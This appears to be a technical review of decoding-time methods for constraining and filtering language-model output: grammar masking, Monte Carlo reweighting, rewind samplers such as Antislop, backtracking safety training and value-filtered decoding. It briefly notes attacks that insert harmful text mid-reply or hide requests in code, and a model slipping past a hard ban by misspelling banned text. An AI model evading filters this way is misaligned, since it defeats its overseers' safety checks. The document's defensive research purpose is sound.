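AdapTrack uses the same information immediately, while writing the first output. When the mask bans "rank", the probability of starting with "matrix" should fall from 60.46% to 0.55%. AdapTrack therefore keeps "matrix" with probability 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9%, and otherwise deletes it and draws a different first token. As a result, "matrix" starts 0.55% of outputs, as it should. A ban that removes little probability rarely triggers a rewind. The result is correct relative to the errors found so far, since AdapTrack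 treats unvisited branches as free of errors.

On Park and colleagues' problems, Li, Li and colleagues report average KL scores of 11.37 for masking, 12.05 for ASAp and 9.31 for AdapTrack on string programs. For binary-number formulas, AdapTrack barely improved on masking (7.04 against 7.13). Scores for a given problem all include the same unknown constant, so only the differences between methods are meaningful. AdapTrack called the language model about 20% more often than masking when the old function names were legal and 60% more often when they weren't. Going back at most two to eight tokens gave most of the benefit, but function names are short, and a paragraph may start to go wrong much further back.

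### Redrawing and reweighting whole outputs

Markov chain Monte Carlo starts with a finished output and repeatedly considers replacing it. In the version from *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, the system keeps a randomly chosen prefix of the current output, redraws the rest under the mask and decides whether to accept the new version. The acceptance probability is

min{1, [p(new) × q(old | new)] / [p(old) × q(new | old)]}

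where p is the model's own probability for an output and q is the chance of proposing one output from the other. Dividing by q cancels the advantage that masking gives to some outputs. If the system redraws the PyTorch function name from the beginning each time, it always accepts a change from `matrix_power` to `linalg.matrix_rank`, but it accepts the reverse change only about 0.4% of the time.

The researchers tried three ways to choose how much to keep. After ten steps with Llama 3.1 8B, their measure of KL divergence was 2.1 times lower than for masking when they chose the cut point at random, 2.4 times lower when they favoured points where the model was uncertain, and 5.1 times lower when they always regenerated the whole output. Keeping part of an old output evidently slows the correction, because the kept part still reflects the mask's bias. The correction requires up to ten further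 generations per final output.

The team also used the outputs to start a fuzzer, a program that looks for bugs by running software on many unusual inputs. Cutting at uncertain points led the fuzzer to 33.7% of the branches in a database engine's code, the highest figure of any method, compared with 28.3% for masked outputs. It beat full restarts even though they stayed closest to the model's distribution, with a slightly lower KL divergence.

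Sequential Monte Carlo, which Lew and colleagues applied to language models in 2023, writes several drafts in parallel and gives each a weight. At every step, it multiplies a draft's weight by the share of probability that the mask kept. If a draft has reached "matrix_", its weight would fall to 0.4% of its previous value. The system periodically redraws the set of drafts in proportion to their weights, so a draft that began with "linalg" would probably replace the "matrix_" draft. Here "resampling" means copying high-weight drafts and dropping low-weight ones, and no filter rejects a finished reply.

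The weights can also include checks that are too slow to run on every candidate token, such as executing a partly written program. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* on data-science code, database queries, goal inference and molecule design. With this method, small open models outperformed models more than eight times their size. The method needed a fifth to a tenth as many drafts as methods that applied the constraints only at the end. Removing the weight correction, the slow checks or the redrawing of drafts reduced accuracy. The most accurate methods were also the closest to the target distribution.

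Tuccio and colleagues got mixed results from sequential Monte Carlo with a 1-billion-parameter model and ten drafts. It raised the F1 score for listing names from 0.434 to 0.578. But when the model translated English into glosses (written labels for signs in a sign language), the method lowered a word-overlap score from 0.339 with plain masking to 0.236. Weighting only finished drafts scored 0.302, also worse than plain masking, so judging unfinished text was not the only problem. These methods help most when the model's probabilities and any extra checks predict quality well.

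### Predicting survival in advance

The corrections above require extra computation for every output. Özgü and colleagues do most of it beforehand by training a small predictor called SHIM. They draw 1,000 unconstrained outputs for a grammar, run each through the parser and label it legal or illegal. The predictor learns to estimate the chance of a legal ending from the parser's position, any partly written symbol and the candidate next token. During generation, the system multiplies each legal token's probability by this estimate and rescales the results to sum to 1, which approximates the exact survival-weighted rule.

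| Method | Mean KL divergence, 14 grammars | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, limited to 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, next token only | 0.129 | 2.45 |
| SHIM, all inputs, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, all inputs, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |

Logistic regression made generation faster than masking alone, probably because it led to fewer long, forced endings. Fitting it takes at most five minutes but must be repeated for each new grammar or language model. The gains were less reliable on database queries. On one that combined two tables, the full logistic version had a divergence of 0.375, against 0.251 for masking. On another, SHIM had a divergence of 1.99 when it used only the next token, against 0.08 for masking, because several column names differed only after many tokens. On the full database grammar, ASAp took about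 84 minutes per output, while SHIM took three to four seconds.

Nie and colleagues compared ways of estimating survival on the toy bracket task, where masking had a total variation distance of 0.418. Looking one token ahead reduced the distance to 0.359 with almost no extra computation, but raised it from 0.575 to 0.622 on one JSON format. On the bracket task, writing eight trial continuations for each candidate token reduced the distance to 0.018, but took about 86 extra model runs per token written, far too many for live use.

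Moving the correction into training avoids extra work per output, but each new grammar requires new training. Tuccio and colleagues trained models to prefer legal outputs that had high probability under the original model and from which it could reconstruct the input. Scores rose by an average of 9.8 points over plain masking on three tasks.

### What speculative decoding samples

Many services speed up generation with speculative decoding. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the draft model gave a token a probability of 80% and the large model gives it 60%, the system keeps the token three-quarters of the time. When it rejects a token, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the draft model did. The output has exactly the large model's distribution, so these rejections affect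 only the speed of generation.

Nie and colleagues prove that when a grammar masks both models in speculative decoding, the output follows the large model's masked distribution, with all its distortion, rather than the conditional distribution. In 33 combinations of model and grammar, the outputs were within 0.007 of that prediction in total variation distance. For the toy bracket task, the team used a cost model to estimate that speculative decoding would raise the speed from 16.0 to 76.8 tokens per second. The distance from the conditional distribution stayed at 0.418.

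The remedy is to weight the large model's probabilities by survival before the check. Using exact survival values reduced the distance to 0.014 without changing the speed. Calculating those values in advance is practical only for grammars small enough to enumerate.

### From grammars to conversation

These experiments scored code, formulas and structured data, so they give only indirect evidence about chat, but the same mechanism should apply. A chat model can get locked into a crunchy carrot cake, just as the code model got locked into "matrix_". Chat models probably also fall into loops like "return true and", because a chat model too continues the pattern of an awkward phrase that a filter has forced into its output.

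A parser can establish that a partial program has no legal ending. Loula and colleagues similarly assume that once a partial text scores zero, every continuation of it does too. This assumption fails for judgments such as "harmful" or "out of character", because later text can change them. A reply may repeat a racist claim in order to refute it, and a character may tell a lie that the next sentence reveals as a joke. If a filter rejects the opening, the system never writes the acceptable ending, and reweighting the surviving drafts cannot restore it.

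A chat operator therefore needs to judge unfinished text separately from complete text. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) specifies one score for complete texts and another for prefixes, even for constraints with yes-or-no answers. In chat, both scores would normally come from a fallible classifier, which would have less text to judge when scoring a prefix.

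Errors in that classifier matter most when few continuations are acceptable. Nie and colleagues prove that if every survival estimate is within δ of the truth, and the allowed tokens have an average survival probability of *m*, the total variation distance for the next token is at most δ/(*m* − δ), provided *m* > δ. With an error of 0.05, the bound is 0.06 when average survival is 0.9. When average survival is 0.1, as it easily can be when a chat model receives a harmful request, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing.

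Speed is another obstacle, because a parser can check tens of thousands of candidate tokens at once, but a guard model would normally have to read each candidate continuation separately. That favours sequential Monte Carlo, which can run a slow check once per draft. A SHIM-style predictor could also learn from finished chat replies that a filter has accepted or rejected. But it would have no parser state to summarise the conversation, and each new user message would change the survival probabilities it had to predict. ASAp suits chat poorly because it learns over many outputs to one prompt, and a user usually wants only one reply.

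An operator may not need any of these methods for most chat requests. Researchers developed them largely for tasks where almost every unconstrained output violates the constraint. If a filter passes 95% of replies to an ordinary request, whole-reply rejection is exact and takes 1.05 attempts on average.

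## Rewinding and resampling phrases and sentences

A grammar mask can block illegal tokens before the model samples them, because a parser can identify them immediately. Unwanted prose often takes several tokens to recognise. A reply that begins "It's not" may or may not become the cliché "It's not X, it's Y", so the system has to let the model write the phrase and then go back and replace it.

### How the Antislop sampler works

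In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) built a system to remove "slop", slang for the stock phrases of AI-generated prose. They identified these phrases by comparing 2,000 stories by each model they tested with human writing. Google's Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people do.

The sampler records every token and the probabilities of its alternatives. After each new token, it checks whether the text contains a banned pattern. If it does, the sampler deletes the text from the pattern's first token onward, multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10*s*) and draws again. The ban strength *s* runs from 0, which has no effect, to 1, which divides the probability by ten billion. Before the draw, a setting called min-p removes any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's, so that the sampler doesn't replace the banned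 text with nonsense. If the sampler draws the same token again, it ignores the violation at that position, because it could otherwise loop forever.

The simpler alternative, token banning, blocks the first token of each pattern everywhere. If the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, divides "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning the word also blocks every other word that starts with the token "cat".

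The team tested both methods on Gemma 3 12B with lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns, generating 1,000 pieces of creative writing for each condition. GPT-5 scored the writing on grammar, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality. Unfiltered Gemma scored 67.8 out of 100, and the sampler scored higher while removing every banned pattern. The score for token banning fell to 28 with the longest list, and its output was repetitive, misspelled and often incoherent.

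This is good evidence that rewinding can leave prose intact, because a long list can trigger hundreds of rewinds in one piece. But clichés usually have easy substitutes. GPT-5 may also have scored stories higher for having fewer clichés, which could hide some clumsy joins, and no human readers checked the scores.

The sampler cut generation speed by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000, which is about 25 times slower. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures, since few users would ban so many phrases. To avoid the delay, they also trained Gemma to prefer the alternatives, which removed 83–92% of the patterns with little change in judged quality.

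To see how the sampler changes probabilities, suppose the catering assistant has written "Fold in a cup of", and its next token is "pine" 40% of the time. Half of those continuations become "pine nuts", which the filter bans, and half become "pineapple".

| Method | Pine nuts | Pineapple | Other ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Ban the token "pine" everywhere | 0% | 0% | 100% |
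| Mask "nuts" after "pine" | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Rewind to before "pine", redraw without a penalty | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Rewind to before "pine", redraw at full ban strength | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Redrawing without a penalty gives the correct conditional probabilities for this choice. Antislop at full strength comes close, but it produces "pineapple" a little less often than it should because, after one failure, it blocks "pine" at that position regardless of what might have followed.

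### When there is no good substitute

A full-strength ban causes problems when the user has asked for the banned word. Paech and colleagues give the example of an essay on tapestry weaving, with "tapestry" on the banned list. After "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next most likely token, "Mural", only 0.0005, so a full-strength ban would make the essay about the wrong craft.

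The proposed solution is a soft ban, which at a strength of 0.2 lowers the probability of "Tapestry" to 0.0099. "Mural" is about 5% as likely as "Tapestry", and min-p in this example removes any candidate less than 10% as likely as the top one. "Tapestry" is therefore the only candidate left, and the essay stays on its subject. If "Mural" had started with a probability of 0.1, min-p would have removed "Tapestry" instead, and the model would have written "Mural".

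To test this, the team asked for stories that used a banned phrase exactly three times. A strength of 0.4 let the model use the phrase when the prompt required it, while still removing about 90% of banned phrases from ordinary writing. The right strength depends on how certain the model is. In the tapestry example, a strength of 0.4 would make "Tapestry" less likely than "Mural" and change the essay's subject at least five times out of six.

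An operator who wants to block dangerous instructions can't rely on a soft ban, because it lets the banned text through when the user's request makes that text very likely. Under a hard ban, the model must refuse, change the subject or get past the filter by spelling the banned text slightly differently.

### How far to go back

Antislop returns to the start of the banned phrase. For a cliché this is usually far enough, since the words before it would suit many other phrases. Other faults begin before the text that the filter flags. In the carrot cake recipe, the filter flags "walnuts", but the fault began when the model wrote "plenty of crunch". *Autoregressive, Yet Revisable* (2026), a paper on secure code, calls this the "Commitment Trap", in which everything the model writes is conditioned on what it has already written.

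Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?*, studied how to choose the rewind point when a model writes code. Their system checks the program after each line and, if a test fails, returns to the line named in the error message. The actual mistake can be earlier in the program, though, so short rewinds may keep returning to the same place. After two consecutive failures at one location, the system instead goes back to the statement where the model was least certain.

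They compared this with regenerating the whole program on the same token budget. Across seven models and five sets of programming problems, rewinding raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt by up to 26 percentage points. The uncertainty measure added a little, but most of the gain came from using the error messages, which can include a line number. Chat filters seldom provide anything that precise.

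A system that always picks the most likely token, as Wu and colleagues' does, can also get stuck, because it will write the rejected text again. They reduce the weight of the failed branch's first token by 10% after each failure. If these penalties accumulate, a token that starts out twice as likely as the next most likely one falls below it after seven failures. This mild penalty preserves good continuations that share the failed branch's first token, such as "pineapple", but the system may need many attempts.

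Rewinding to the last text that passed the filter doesn't guarantee that the next continuation will be safe. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) tests a detector that reads a model's internal state, using 500 prefixes that contain only text labelled safe and eight sampled continuations from each. The higher the detector's score at the end of the prefix, the more continuations became unsafe. For some prefixes, three to five of the eight did. A filter that checks only the existing text would keep such a prefix, even though each continuation has only about a one in two chance of staying safe. A score that predicts what comes next could be used to reject the prefix, or to help choose among several candidate continuations.

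For some requests, even a long rewind may change little. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four models that write out their reasoning before answering. They cut the reasoning off at various points and sampled eight answers from each cut. After only 20% of the reasoning, the answers from one cut nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. The request itself, rather than the early reasoning, seems to determine much of this outcome, because the researchers could predict refusal with 76–88% balanced accuracy from the model's internal state at the first reasoning token. Even rewinding to the start would therefore often lead to the same result.

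Training can teach a model to recover from a bad position instead. *Self-ReSET* (2026) cuts failed reasoning at the earliest unsafe point and trains the model to continue safely from there. The paper found recovery easier to teach there, before the model had fully committed to the unsafe line of thought.

The length of the rewind also affects the distribution of replies. Kang and colleagues' system rewinds one sentence or claim at a time. They state a theorem that, without added noise, the system samples exactly from the conditional distribution. They assume that if the filter rejects a prefix, it also rejects every reply beginning with that prefix. The two carrot cake openings are a counterexample, because they satisfy this assumption but the system would keep them in a 50:50 ratio instead of the correct 90:10.

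### When the cut falls inside a word

A rewind can also fail because of tokenization. Models are trained on text that a tokenizer has split in one standard way, and a cut in the wrong place can produce a split that never appeared in training.

*Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "natural language processin", where the next letter should be "g". A small Llama model gave "g" a probability of only 0.002. Its tokenizer always encodes " processing" as a single token, so the pieces " process" and "in" followed by "g" never appeared in training. The unusual split is therefore evidence that the word is not "processing".

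The team measured the effect by asking models to repeat a sentence and supplying the first part of the answer. In some prompts, the supplied part ended at a natural break that fell inside a token. The table shows how often Qwen3-32B continued correctly.

| Where the supplied text ended | Chinese | German | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a token | 15% | 16% | 5% |
| At the token boundary before it | 94% | 89% | 88% |
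| Inside a token, with token healing | 99% | 83% | 94% |
| Inside a token, with ByteSampler | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Token healing removes the last token and makes the model write a replacement that begins with the same characters. ByteSampler considers every valid way of splitting the end of the text into tokens and needed, on average, about one extra model run or less. Larger models did no better than small ones, possibly because larger models have learned the tokenizer's rules more thoroughly. An earlier method, from *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* (2024), calculates the probability of the next character from the model's token probabilities, also without retraining.

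The problem is uncommon in English because tokens rarely run past the end of a word. However, they usually include the space before the word, so a service that deletes "walnuts" but leaves the space can still cause an error. In Chinese, 14–25% of word boundaries fell inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. In code, more than half of punctuation marks ended inside a token for most tokenizers. *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* (2024) found that models with one type of tokenizer needed token healing to write valid code from a standard set of prompts, but token healing made very little difference with the Llama and GPT-4 tokenizers.

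A service avoids these errors if it stores the model's own tokens and cuts between them. The errors can occur when the service treats the reply as plain text, which it might do if its filter reports character positions or if it passes the unfinished reply to a fallback model with a different tokenizer.

### What stays in the model's input

Safety systems that replace part of a reply differ in whether they keep the rejected text in the model's input. In CARE, asking the model to criticise its flagged reply worked better than erasing the reply. Other methods train the model to decide when to go back, and these keep the rejected text in the input.

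Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to write a special reset token after an unsafe start and then begin the reply again. The user receives only the text after the token, so the visible reply has no splice point. The model still has the unsafe start in its input, which may help it avoid repeating the mistake.

When the models always chose the most likely token, the reset method reduced unsafe replies on four sets of harmful prompts from 5.2% to 1.5% for Llama 3 8B and from 10.8% to 6.1% for Gemma 2 2B. With ordinary random sampling, 14.4% of the standard Llama model's replies were unsafe, compared with 2.8% of the reset model's. Drawing one reply from the reset model was safer than drawing two from the standard model and keeping the safer one. The reset model had also received different training, so it is unclear how much of the improvement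 came from keeping the rejected text in view.

The reset model had many false alarms. Llama reset on 49.9% of the harmful prompts, far more often than the standard model gave unsafe replies. Users waited about a second longer for the first useful token, and useful tokens per second fell by 12%. A small penalty on the reset token removed most of the slowdown and kept safety similar.

The method in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* replaces only the faulty passage. The model writes a label for the type of violation and a command to "backtrack by X tokens". The service deletes that many tokens from the user's copy, but the model's input still contains the deleted text and the command, so the model may later refer to text the user can't see. In a recipe, it might backtrack over "Toast the walnuts" and later mention "the toasted pieces", which would make sense only to someone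 who had read the deleted line.

The training discourages such mistakes. The researchers inserted harmful passages into good answers and taught the model to delete them and continue with the original text, which already fitted what came before the insertion. In a second stage, a judge model scored a correction +1 if it left the reply safe, coherent and useful, and −0.2 if it didn't. A needless deletion scored −0.5 and an uncorrected violation −1.

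The rate of harmful replies to a set of real users' requests fell from 24–28% to 1–2% across five models. Blocking the backtracking command in one of the trained models raised the rate from 1% to 18%, so most of the benefit came from the corrections themselves. The method also cut the success rate of attacks that insert harmful text partway through a reply, from 68–81% to 3–7%.

*Think Twice, Generate Once* (Phan, Li and Lei, 2025) describes a system that erases rejected text without retraining the chat model. Every 32 tokens, the system asks the model whether the text so far is harmful and compares the probabilities of "harmless" and "harmful" as the next word. This question never appears in the reply. If "harmful" is more likely, the system returns to the last checkpoint that passed. The model can then resample, or the system can give a safe fallback reply, so some of the improvement may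 come from fixed refusals.

On one set of harmful prompts, a single check cut Llama 3.1 8B's unsafe replies from 77.5% to 11.1%, and checking to the end of the reply cut them to 5.9%. The method depends on the model recognising harm in its own text. An attack that hides the request in computer code still succeeded 61% of the time, down from 96%. Checking every 16 tokens later proved a better compromise between safety and speed than checking every 32. Phan and colleagues warn that false alarms can cause needless rewinds and make the text less fluent.

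| Method | Rejected text stays in the model's input | Harmful replies | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset token, Llama 3 8B | Yes | 5.2% → 1.5% | 6.68 → 7.12 (MT-Bench) |
| Backtrack by X, Llama 3 8B | Yes | 27% → 1% | 66.3% → 66.6% (MMLU) |
| Checkpoints, Llama 3.1 8B | No | 77.5% → 5.9% | 60.8% → 61.2% (MMLU) |

The table can't be used to rank the methods, because each was tested on different harmful prompts. MT-Bench is a set of multi-turn questions scored out of 10, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam. Neither is a good measure of the quality of repaired replies, because harmless questions seldom trigger a rewind. Zhang and colleagues report that their models virtually never reset in tests unrelated to safety. The scores therefore show that the safety method left ordinary replies alone. Antislop's quality scores are more informative about splices, because they come from text that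 the sampler had rewound.

### Remasking in diffusion models

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, using the text on both sides, rather than writing from left to right. A system can therefore blank out a bad passage and have the model fill it again without deleting everything after it.

The model rarely makes such repairs unprompted. Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, found that in successful attacks on the model LLaDA, 72% of risky tokens were still risky 96 steps after the model filled them in. Their system checks the first 32 tokens of the reply. If a detector flags them, the system blanks them out along with 80% of the user's prompt, and adjusts the model's internal state to favour safe text as the model fills the gaps.

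On one set of harmful prompts, the average success rate of three kinds of attack on LLaDA fell from 41.4% to 22.7%. On another model, Dream, it fell only from 18.5% to 17.3%, while DiffuGuard, an earlier defence based on remasking, raised it to 42.2%. These results combine remasking with the internal adjustment, so they don't isolate the effect of either one. Unlike the other methods, this one also blanks out part of the prompt, so after a false alarm the model has to answer a harmless question with some of its text missing.

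### Rejecting sentences to add a watermark

Safety filters are a poor way to study how rejection itself affects writing, because they also change what the reply says. Some watermarking systems reject sentences for reasons unrelated to quality. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets software identify AI-generated text later.

*SemStamp* (2023) randomly divides the space of sentence meanings into regions. The previous sentence determines which regions are allowed, and the system resamples the next sentence until its meaning falls in one of them. This made generation about 5 times slower, or 21 times slower when the system also rejected sentences close to a boundary. If time is proportional to the number of samples, the system discarded roughly 80–95% of sentences.

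Even so, *k-SemStamp* (2024), which describes an improved version, found that text from both versions matched unwatermarked text in perplexity, variety of wording and variety of meaning. Two watermarks that changed the probabilities of individual tokens made perplexity noticeably worse. Each accepted sentence is one the model might have written anyway, and unlike the nut filter, a random rule shouldn't systematically reject the continuations of one opening more often than another's. Heavy rejection thus appears to do little harm to the wording when survival probabilities are similar across openings, though these measures could easily miss a poor connection between two fluent sentences.

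*SAMark* (2026), a later watermarking paper, says that confining each sentence to a single region reduced text quality in the original SemStamp. It also notes that simple checks for repeated words miss sentences that repeat an earlier idea in different words.

*PMark* (2025) shows that, once the allowed region is fixed, an accepted sentence exactly follows the model's distribution within that region. The overall distribution of text can still change if the regions are not equally probable. Suppose the model's next sentence would fall in one region 70% of the time and in the other 30%. If the watermark picks the region by coin toss, each supplies half the sentences, so the share from the less likely region rises from 30% to 50%. *PMark* notes that SemStamp's random regions are not guaranteed to be equally probable.

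*SimMark* (2025) accepts or rejects a sentence based on how similar its meaning is to that of the previous one. It reports that this preserves text quality, but similarity between neighbouring sentences is itself part of coherence, so the result does not separate the effect of rejecting sentences from the effect of the similarity rule.

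## Search guided by a reward or safety score

A guided search scores possible continuations as the model writes and favours those likely to lead to a high-scoring reply, whereas rewinding begins only after the model has written something wrong. Since the reply isn't finished, the system has to predict its final score from the prefix.

### The value of a prefix

The value function V gives the average final score that replies would get if the model continued from a prefix with no intervention:

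V(prefix) = Σ p(continuation | prefix) × score(prefix + continuation)

The sum covers every possible continuation. If a safe reply scores 1 and an unsafe one scores 0, V equals the survival probability h. For the school catering assistant, V is 0.9 after the soft opening, 0.1 after the crunchy one, and 0.5 before the model has written anything.

The score can also come from a reward model. Researchers train such a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt until it tends to score the reply that people preferred higher. Because the training only compares replies, a reward of 12 doesn't mean that a reply is twice as good as one with a reward of 6.

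Calculating V exactly is impractical for the same reason as calculating h. Some systems train a network to estimate it. Others apply an ordinary reward model to the unfinished reply and treat its score as V, which is easier but less reliable.

### How the score changes the sampling

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, apply a reward model at every token. Their system takes the *k* most likely next tokens and gives each a combined score:

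combined score = model's own score + w × reward(prefix + token)

The main version always picks the token with the highest combined score. If *w* is 1.5, a reward one point higher makes up for a model score up to 1.5 points lower. Another version picks tokens at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a network to estimate V and use it to reweight the next-token probabilities:

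new probability ∝ p(token | prefix) × exp(λ × V(prefix + token))

A larger λ steers more strongly, and λ = 0 leaves the model's distribution unchanged. For each token, this rule gives the best trade-off between raising V and staying close to the base model in KL divergence. The team also tested a blockwise version, which draws several candidate blocks of up to 32 tokens from the unmodified model, keeps the one with the highest V and continues from there. A service can show each block as soon as it is chosen, whereas choosing among whole replies makes the user wait until all of them are finished.

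CARDS, a system from Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, uses prefix rejection with a soft pass mark. It ends a segment when the model becomes uncertain about the next token, which tends to happen where a new idea begins. It then scores the text so far with a reward model and accepts the segment with this probability:

min{1, exp[(reward − τ) / β]}

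Here τ is a target that rises as the reply gets longer, and β sets the tolerance for segments below it. On Llama 7B, CARDS took 76 minutes to produce 100 replies, compared with 235 minutes for choosing the best of 20 full replies. ARGS took 239 minutes because it called the reward model 5,120 times per reply.

In *STARS*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) check every 15 or 30 tokens instead. They argue that a model can be confidently wrong, and that CARDS may then let it write a long false passage before checking. Fixed lengths also let a service check many users' replies at once. With 15-token segments, STARS discarded an average of 15 tokens per rejection and delivered 185 tokens per second, compared with 45 and 120.5 for CARDS.

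Different rules can produce very different text from the same values. The table shows a simplified case in which the catering assistant chooses its opening in a single draw and the system has the exact values of V.

| Rule | Soft opening | Crunchy opening |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 50% | 50% |
| Whole-reply rejection | 90% | 10% |
| Controlled decoding, λ = 1 | 69% | 31% |
| Controlled decoding, λ = 10 | 99.97% | 0.03% |
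| CARDS rule, τ = 0.5, β = 0.1 | 98% | 2% |
| ARGS, always taking the top score | 100% | 0% |

Weighting each finished recipe by exp(λ × score) cannot push the split beyond 90:10, however large λ is, because it can only remove recipes that fail. Controlled decoding can push the split further because it puts the average score in the exponent, which makes every crunchy recipe less likely because most of them fail. At λ = 10, it loses nearly all the acceptable crunchy recipes, including those with toasted seeds. Prefix rejection had the opposite problem because it kept too many crunchy openings.

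### Why a score can mislead on fragments

A reward model trained on finished replies scores the text it is given, but V depends on what comes next. "This carrot cake has plenty of crunch" doesn't mention nuts, so a reward model may not penalize it. An unfinished recipe may also score badly because it has no baking time yet, while a one-line refusal already looks complete.

Evidence on the size of this problem is mixed. Li, Wang and colleagues found that rewards for segments cut at points of uncertainty correlated strongly with rewards for the full reply. *TreeBoN* (2024), which describes a tree search over partial replies, found little correlation for the first third of replies longer than 128 tokens, even when the cut fell at the end of a complete idea. Li, Wang and colleagues did not test replies that long. Quamar and colleagues warn that reward models can be miscalibrated on partial text,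 but they use an ordinary one because models trained to score each step are harder to obtain.

Training on prefixes avoids the mismatch but introduces other errors. Mudgal and colleagues tested their value estimators on pairs of finished replies. The estimators picked the reply people preferred about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for an ordinary reward model. The researchers suspect that the training data is noisy, since the label for each prefix is a final score that also depends on everything the model writes afterwards.

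Safety may be easier to predict than general quality. Einbinder and colleagues trained a small network to estimate V from the chat model's internal state. Using only the first quarter of each reply, the network ranked a random safe reply above a random unsafe one about 95% of the time, nearly as often as when it used the last quarter. Its probability estimates were less accurate, with an average calibration error of 13 to 20 percentage points across the three datasets. An estimator like this can separate good prefixes from bad ones, but its errors will affect any rule that depends on the exact value of V.

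### Value-filtered decoding

Einbinder and colleagues designed value-filtered decoding to use V only to accept or reject tokens. A token passes if V(prefix + token) is at least a threshold *c*. The system draws one token and keeps it if it passes. Otherwise, it draws up to 39 more and keeps the first that passes. If all 40 fail, it uses the one with the highest V.

This fallback matters most when a bad token has a very high probability. If the probability is 99%, all 40 draws will produce that token about two-thirds of the time, and the system will then write it anyway. *Token-level Accept or Reject* (2025) describes a similar method that removes each rejected token from the candidates, so the system can't draw it again. This applies the filter more strictly but may force in a word that doesn't fit, as a hard ban on "tapestry" would in an essay about weaving.

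If V is exact and at least one token always passes, the filter can't make replies less safe on average. The value of a prefix is the average value after the next token, so removing the lowest-value tokens can't lower it.

The method also limits needless interventions, meaning changes to replies that would have been safe without a filter. Suppose the model writes 1,000 replies to one prompt, of which 900 are safe, and the threshold is 0.3. Stop each reply at the first point where V falls below 0.3. At that point its chance of ending safely is below 30%, so for every three safe replies stopped, there must on average be at least seven unsafe ones. Only 100 replies are unsafe, so on average the filter can stop no more than 43 safe ones, or 4.8% of the 900. In general, if a share *p* of unfiltered replies is safe, the share of safe replies that the filter disturbs is at most

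[c / (1 − c)] × [(1 − p) / p]

The paper proves this with a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Among replies that will end safely, the odds against safety, (1 − V)/V, are a martingale. A gambler who can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 21 chance of ever having 21 times the starting stake. In the example, the odds against safety start at 0.1/0.9 and must grow 21-fold for V to fall to 0.3, so this happens in at most 1 in 21 safe replies, the same 4.8%.

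For the same threshold, the bound is 43% when half of the model's replies are safe. When only one in ten is safe, the formula gives a number above 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound is most useful for ordinary requests.

It also assumes that V is exact. To allow for errors, the team ran the estimator on a separate calibration set of safe replies and recorded the lowest V in each one. If an operator wants to disturb at most 5% of safe replies, the system sets the threshold so that just under 5% of the calibration replies ever fall below it. This guarantee holds even if the estimator is bad, provided new conversations resemble the calibration set, but a bad estimator forces a low threshold that catches few unsafe replies. The limit is an average over all prompts, so safe replies on sensitive subjects could receive most of the interventions while the total stays within 5%.

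### Safety gains and changes to safe replies

The team tested the method with Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B on prompts from three safety datasets, including HH-RLHF, a set of conversations in which crowd workers chose the more helpful and harmless of two replies. For the comparison below, the team chose settings meant to give both methods similar values of V.

| Share of harmless replies | No filter | Controlled decoding | Value filter |
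|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% |

The three-point gap on HH-RLHF is small relative to the standard error of about two points on each figure. Controlled decoding also ran at λ = 0.2, the weakest setting the team tried, where it could change the relative odds of two tokens by at most 22% at each step. The results show a clear advantage only on PKU-SafeRLHF and only at these settings.

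When the researchers added random noise to the estimates of V, the value filter remained safer than controlled decoding in 11 of 12 comparisons. Errors affect the filter only when they move a token across the threshold, whereas every error changes the exponential weights used in controlled decoding. If estimates are off by up to 0.05 and λ is 10, the next-token distribution under controlled decoding can shift by as much as 0.24 in total variation distance. The filter's distribution can shift even more when many likely tokens have values close to *c*.

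The 93.5% result on HH-RLHF came with a high limit on needless interventions. The next table shows how the results on that dataset changed with the limit.

| Limit on safe replies disturbed | Harmless | Helpful | Replies left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% |

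With a 5% limit, replies were no safer than the base model's. With a 45% limit, the filter changed more than half of all replies. Only 16% of unfiltered replies were unsafe, so most of the changed replies must have been safe already. With an 85% limit, 68% of replies reached a point where all 40 candidates failed and the system had to use its fallback.

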